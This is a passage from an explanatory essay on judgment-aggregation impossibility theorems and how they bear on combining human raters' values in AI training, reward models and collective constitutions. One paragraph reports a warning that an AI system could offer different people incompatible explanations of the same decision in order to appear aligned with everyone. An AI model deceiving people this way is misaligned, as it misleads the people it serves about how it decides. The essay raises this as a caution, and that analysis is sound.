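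Another way to relax Arrow's assumptions is to ask the group for choices instead of a ranking. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, study choice functions, which pick one or more acceptable options from every menu. Each issue is whether a given option is acceptable from a given menu. They assume unanimity, independence and monotonicity, and require the group's choices to meet the same coherence conditions as its members' choices. Which aggregation rules satisfy these requirements depends on the coherence conditions.

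Most of the reasoning relies on two coherence conditions. *Contraction* means that an option acceptable from a menu stays acceptable when other options are removed. *Expansion* means that an option acceptable from each of two menus is acceptable from the combined menu.

| Coherence required | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| contraction and expansion | dictatorships |
| expansion only, with at least four options | one person dictates on every menu except the full one, where she can make an option acceptable but can't always exclude one |
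| contraction, and removing rejected options never makes others acceptable | an option is acceptable if anyone in a fixed subgroup finds it acceptable |
| none, except that some option must be acceptable | includes quota rules that treat everyone equally |

Expansion is therefore the main source of the dictatorship. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If the group accepts whatever either person would choose, B is acceptable when the choice is between A and B, and also when it is between B and C. But neither person would choose B from all three, so the group violates expansion.

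The quotas in the last row have to be low. When nine people each choose at least one of three options, some option must have at least three supporters, but there may be none with four. A quota of four could therefore rule out every option.

Kretz and Puppe acknowledge that their version of independence is stronger than Arrow's. It excludes approval voting, which chooses the options with the most supporters, because whether an option wins depends on the support for its rivals. A weaker condition, which lets the group consider everyone's choices from the whole menu, permits approval voting, although approval voting can still violate contraction.

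### Other kinds of questions

In the model behind the earlier wells example, Nagai and Ono also allow each "it must be that" to move a claim more than one place around the ring. Each question is whether the claim holds in every situation in a certain group. The group includes a starting situation and the one a single move further on, and may include some or all of the situations between them.

Unanimity and unbiasedness force a dictatorship if each move covers less than a third of the ring and its length shares no factor greater than 1 with the number of situations. The condition on factors ensures that repeated moves reach every situation. With eight situations and moves of two places, they would reach only four.

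Many questions have more than two possible answers. In a committee that must appoint a president and a treasurer from Ann, Ben and Cal, each post is an issue with three possible answers, and nobody may hold both posts. Suppose four members make these proposals:

| | President | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ann | Ben |
| Member 2 | Ann | Cal |
| Member 3 | Ben | Ann |
| Member 4 | Cal | Ann |

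Ann has the most support for each post, so the committee can't appoint the most popular person to each. Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, prove that only dictatorships satisfy independence and unanimity in problems of this kind. Their result applies whenever there are at least two posts, at least three candidates and at least as many candidates as posts.

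They also give a general test for problems where at least one issue has more than two possible answers. If such a problem is totally blocked, in a sense adapted to many answers, and no non-dictatorial rule exists for small groups, then none exists for larger ones. Under unanimity, it is enough to check groups with no more members than there are possible answers. If the group's answer to each question must also be one that some member gave, groups of up to three are enough. A computer can therefore settle any given case in a finite number of steps, although the number of rules to check can be very large.

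### Numerical estimates

The same problem arises when people estimate quantities. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts predict a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All agree that GDP is the product of the other two:

| | Productivity (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
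| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| *Median* | *106,000* | *26 million* | *2,900 billion* |
| *Average* | *103,000* | *30 million* | *about 3,016 billion* |

Each expert's estimates are consistent with one another, but the medians are not. Median productivity times median employment is 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Using averages doesn't fix this, because average productivity times average employment is 3,090 billion, which differs from the average GDP estimate.

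Any two of the three medians can be true together, but not all three, just as with P, Q and "not both" in the court case. Dietrich and List's 2026 impossibility theorem, introduced earlier for yes/no questions, applies to every problem with this kind of inconsistency among three or more variables. No rule for such a problem can satisfy all the theorem's conditions, with independence now applied to each variable.

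The median fails only collective rationality, while the average also fails the condition that the group's estimates stay the same when another person adopts them. If half the group says 10 and the other half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15.

Dietrich and List consider independence and this last condition the easiest to question. It seems odd to ignore what experts think about productivity and employment when estimating GDP. But giving up either condition allows strategic voting. If the group takes the average of the estimates, an expert who thinks the result is too low can raise it by exaggerating her own estimate. If the group takes the median, exaggerating doesn't help her, because her estimate is already above the median and raising it further leaves the median unchanged.

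Dietrich and List conclude that the median "performs reasonably well" overall. It resists manipulation, and on questions where people tend to be competent, it becomes more accurate as the group grows. But it can still produce inconsistent estimates. That risk disappears in very large groups only if people judge independently and are reliably more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and also more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. Dietrich and List call these assumptions "very unrealistic", since experts share evidence that may mislead them all.

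The median is always consistent if the experts can be lined up so that no variable's estimate falls from one expert to the next. The expert in the middle then has the median estimate for every variable. The experts on the GDP panel can't be lined up this way, because expert 2 has the lowest estimate of productivity but the highest estimate of employment.

The panel could instead take the medians for productivity and employment and calculate GDP from them, which gives 2,756 billion euros. This method always produces consistent estimates, but the result depends on which variables the panel treats as basic. If it started from the medians for GDP and employment, it would keep the GDP estimate of 2,900 billion euros and raise productivity to about 111,500 euros per worker. Dietrich and List note that in complex systems such as economies and climates, there may be no clear way to decide which variables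 are basic.

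## What the theorems imply for combining people's values in an AI system

AI developers often have to combine many people's views into a single set of rules or scores for a model. The impossibility theorems apply to any procedure that gives yes/no verdicts on logically connected propositions, decides each proposition separately, and accepts any consistent views that people may hold. A procedure that lacks one of these features may still work badly, but the theorems don't prove that it must.

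In a made-up example that meets the test, three raters help decide how a model should respond to a question about picking locks. They judge whether the request has a legitimate purpose and whether answering is low-risk. Under the developer's policy, the model answers fully if both are true, partly if only one is true, and not at all if neither is.

| | Legitimate purpose? | Low risk? | Answer fully? | Answer at least partly? |
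|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| *Majority* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* | *yes* |

Suppose an AI system's policy is to answer a request fully if and only if the request is legitimate and low-risk. One majority may judge a request legitimate and another may judge it low-risk, while a third rejects a full answer, which contradicts the policy. Changing the voting threshold won't help. Let P be "the request is legitimate" and Q be "the request is low-risk". If people vote on P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q", then any rule that decides each proposition separately, respects unanimity and always gives complete and consistent judgments is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's judgments always determine the result.

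The developer could instead ask only whether the model should answer fully, partly or not at all. Two raters say partly, so the model answers partly, and the verdict can't contradict another one because there is only one question. But the developer then doesn't learn the raters' reasons, which would help it decide how the model should handle requests that no rater has seen.

### Ways out and their costs

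AI developers already use some of the ways out that List and Pettit describe, though not necessarily with the theorem in mind.

A group can give up universal domain if its members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that, with an odd number of people, majority voting then gives the group the consistent judgments of the person in the middle.

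The three raters can't line up this way, because whoever stands in the middle disagrees with both neighbours about something. Rater 1 would disagree with them about whether to answer fully, rater 2 about the risk, and rater 3 about the purpose. But suppose a discussion persuades rater 3 to agree with rater 2 that answering is risky, and she now opposes any answer. Although the raters still disagree about all four questions, they can now be ordered from permissive to cautious, with rater 2 in the middle. The majority then agrees with rater 2 that the request is legitimate but risky, so the model answers partly.

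It is uncertain whether discussion can produce this pattern. List and Pettit point to research on how discussion can polarize groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI mediators, such as the Habermas machine, that help groups deliberate and converge on shared positions. But a group can agree on a shared statement without its members being aligned on every connected question.

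People's values may also be too varied for List's condition, which requires that people can be ordered along a single line. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of social media moderation, where free expression, protection from harm, cultural norms and fairness can all conflict. One person may be strict about harm but relaxed about offence, and another the reverse. The condition is a little easier to meet if the propositions split into logically separate topics, since people then need to line up only within each topic.

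Giving up anonymity means giving someone special authority. List and Pettit suggest that this person might decide only when the group's votes conflict, and that members might have a right of appeal. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a procedure in which the developer makes the final decision. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models used the disagreements to draft changes to the document. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

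OpenAI had a reason to keep the final say: participants judged individual prompts, so they had little cause to consider whether a permissive rule would enable manipulation on a mass scale. But keeping the final say made the process less legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough.

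People who see a decision but not the rule behind it can also form a false idea of how the system works. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, imagine three people who each care about a different pair of three conditions from Arrow's theorem: the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the absence of a dictator. For any profile of preferences, some outcome is compatible with three different rules, each satisfying one person's pair.

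For example, a system might copy Ann's ranking. It could tell one person that it always copies Ann, which satisfies unanimity and independence. It could tell another that it always gives this ranking whatever people think, which satisfies independence and has no dictator. And it could tell a third that it respects unanimity but copies different people in different cases. Each explanation fits the decision, but at most one can be true. Abramowitz and Mattei warn that an AI system could use such explanations to appear aligned with everyone, and that people might find out only when later decisions don't fit the explanations they were given.

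List and Pettit relax systematicity by having the group vote on some propositions, the premises, and derive the rest from them. If the raters vote on purpose and risk, both pass, so the model answers fully even though two of the three raters oppose a full answer. The premises must be logically independent, or voting on them could produce a contradiction.

People may also disagree about what should count as a premise. Raters might be surer that a model shouldn't give full instructions for picking locks than they are about the purpose of the request or its risk. They would then reason from the verdict back to the premises. Suppose they vote on the full answer first, and each later vote counts only if it fits the earlier results. The order then decides the outcome:

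| Order of votes | Result |
|---|---|
| purpose, risk | legitimate and low-risk: answer fully |
| full answer, purpose | legitimate but risky: answer partly |
| full answer, risk | low-risk but not legitimate: answer partly |

Each order gives the judgments of a different rater, so whoever sets the order can choose among them.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic used the results to train a model. During training, a grader model applied the principles to particular cases by choosing which of two responses better fitted a given principle. OpenAI instead asked people about particular responses and inferred principles from their answers.

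Neither derivation is purely logical. Anthropic had to reword statements such as "The AI should not do X" as instructions for choosing between responses. An instruction such as "choose the less biased response" doesn't determine which response to choose the way a valid contract and a breach together determine liability. OpenAI notes that even a person's stated reasons for a ranking may not support a more general rule.

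The Anthropic project also gave up completeness. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and software sorted them into two opinion groups. Anthropic kept only statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both groups. It left out both the statement that AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights and the statement that AI should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The public constitution therefore didn't settle one of the main value conflicts between the two groups. A model trained on it still has to answer questions that involve this conflict, so something other than the public's vote must determine how it answers.

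List and Pettit give a threshold that always prevents contradictions. If there are k issues, a proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the group. For P, Q and "P and Q", that means more than two thirds, so seven of ten raters are enough. To contradict itself, the group would have to accept three propositions that can't all be true. At most three raters reject each one, so at least one rater would have to accept all three, which no consistent person can do. Seven is still enough if "P or Q" is also on the agenda, because the agenda's minimal inconsistent sets still contain at most three propositions.

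Suppose that four of ten raters accept both premises, three accept only P and three accept only Q. Each premise has seven supporters, enough for the group to accept both. But "P and Q" has four supporters and its negation has six, too few for the group to accept either. If the group must also accept what its judgments entail, the model answers fully with the support of only four raters. The general threshold also rises quickly with the number of issues. Anthropic's own constitution had 58 principles, and for 58 issues the formula requires more than 98 percent support. Broad principles seldom contradict one another outright, so a much lower threshold may work in practice, but it would not guarantee consistency.

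The remaining option is to give up independence and consider all the questions together. A *distance-based rule* picks the consistent judgment set that has the least total disagreement with the members' own. For the three raters, the count is:

| Judgment set | Disagreements with raters 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| legitimate, low-risk, answer fully | 0 + 2 + 2 | 4 |
| legitimate, risky, answer partly | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |
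| not legitimate, low-risk, answer partly | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| not legitimate, risky, don't answer | 4 + 2 + 2 | 8 |

Three sets tie at four, so the group needs a tie-breaker. Larger groups often won't need one, but their verdict on one question can depend on their views about the others. Suppose three of seven raters favour a full answer and four oppose it. If two opponents object only to the purpose and two only to the risk, the full answer wins with the lower total, 8 against 10 for either partial answer. If all four object only to the risk, the partial answer wins with 6 against 8 for the full answer. The same four raters oppose the full answer in both cases, but in the second they share a reason. It seems reasonable to give opponents more weight when they share a reason, but independence forbids it.

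As in the court, giving up independence allows strategic voting. Suppose ties among the original three raters go to the fuller answer. Rater 3 opposes a full answer, but the model gives one. If she copies rater 2's judgments instead of reporting her own, the total for a partial answer falls to 2 and the model gives a partial answer, as she wanted. Dietrich and List point out that whether people use such opportunities depends on what they know about others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful. A rater who sees one request in isolation probably knows too little to try, but people organizing a campaign in an online public vote might know enough.

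### Reward learning as a voting rule

AI developers often train language models on people's judgments by showing them two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. They train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to give responses with high scores. Because the scores rank the responses, combining people's judgments this way resembles Arrow's problem more than List and Pettit's.

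The usual method is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that someone prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r(y) and r(z) are the responses' scores, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. When people disagree, there may be no scores that fit every comparison, so training produces a compromise.

Halpern and colleagues describe that compromise in an ideal case, where the developer knows what share of people prefer each response to every other and can give each response any score. Training then makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, the top-scoring response is the one that a randomly chosen person is most likely to prefer to a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, picks its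 winner the same way. It tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves, and critics say this rewards blandness.

The Borda count always produces a ranking, treats everyone equally and respects unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three people prefer response A to response B and two prefer B to A, so A ranks first. Then someone adds a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to the copy, but each person who prefers A to B also prefers A to the copy, and each person who prefers B to A also prefers the copy to A. The Borda count ranks responses by their average win rate, and A's stays at 60 percent. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the copy, so its average rises to 70 percent and it overtakes A, even though nobody has changed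 their mind about A and B.

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the scores can depend on which responses are sampled. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. Developers still have to decide how to measure similarity.

Actual training differs from the ideal case in two ways. Many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A real reward model also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. This error comes from the reward model,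 because the Borda count never ranks responses against a unanimous preference.

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, works from people's comparisons directly instead of reducing them to scores. It looks for a mix of responses that, on average, does at least as well as any other mix when people compare the two. If three responses form a perfectly balanced majority cycle, the model gives each a third of the time. This treats the responses fairly, but two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

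### Do the theorems make alignment with collective values impossible?

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single model can be aligned with everyone's moral values. By their definition, a model is universally aligned in a situation only if every group accepts everything the model might do there. They claim this is impossible if two groups disagree about some action and the model must always do something that at least one group accepts.

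The conclusion does not follow from those assumptions, because two groups may disagree about a blunt answer but both accept a tactful one. It does follow if no available action is acceptable to every group, but then it is true almost by definition. Leaving some group dissatisfied is also a different problem from List and Pettit's. Any vote that isn't unanimous leaves someone dissatisfied, and groups routinely accept this. List and Pettit showed that a group may fail to reach a coherent position even if its members would gladly accept whatever the vote decided.

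Habib and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that decades of impossibility results show that no rule can combine conflicting moral judgments without violating basic requirements of fairness or autonomy. For Arrow's theorem and its relatives in judgment aggregation, this claim depends on treating independence as one of those requirements. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, argues that independence is implausible when one question bears on another. The raters' views on purpose and risk are surely relevant to whether the model should answer fully. Dietrich proposes that the group's judgment on a proposition should depend only on people's judgments about propositions relevant to it, which allows premise-based voting.

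However, Dietrich proves that for some agendas and some views of what is relevant, his weaker condition still leaves only dictatorships or similarly unattractive rules. Developers who drop independence entirely can choose from many more rules, including distance-based ones, but they have to accept the risk of strategic voting. That risk is a serious drawback, but it does not show that collective alignment is impossible.

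Another reply is that values come in degrees, so raters could say how strongly they approve of something instead of answering yes or no. That alone doesn't help, because Dietrich and List's 2026 theorem also covers degrees of approval on connected questions. Having people grade complete responses, and then picking the response with the highest average grade, does help. This leaves only one choice to make, so the result can't contradict itself.

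Averaging people's scores makes sense only if the scale isn't arbitrary and one person's 0.8 means roughly the same as another's. Ordinary comparisons between two responses don't provide this information. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Each response wins half the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. In some models, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to distinguish this disagreement from indifference.

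A conflict may still be deep when values are graded. In a graded version of their argument, Habib and colleagues suppose that each of N groups scores its favourite action 1 and every other action a low value, ε. A model that chooses equally often among the favourites gives each group an average score of ε + (1 − ε)/N. If ε is 0.2 and each group needs at least 0.5, the model satisfies both groups when there are two, but none when there are three. This result assumes that every available action is one group's favourite and that the other groups strongly dislike it. If the model can also choose a compromise that every group scores at 0.6, it can satisfy them all.

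Some authors think that developers shouldn't try to resolve every disagreement by aggregation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of values should stay visible when people deliberate. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about what a model should do, but not as the final standard. Developers can also avoid needing a single answer by training several models or adapting one to each user, and OpenAI suggests it might eventually offer several defaults that reflect different value systems. This works well for matters such as tone or humour, but much less well for deciding whether to help with a dangerous request, because the people at risk may not be the ones who chose the settings.
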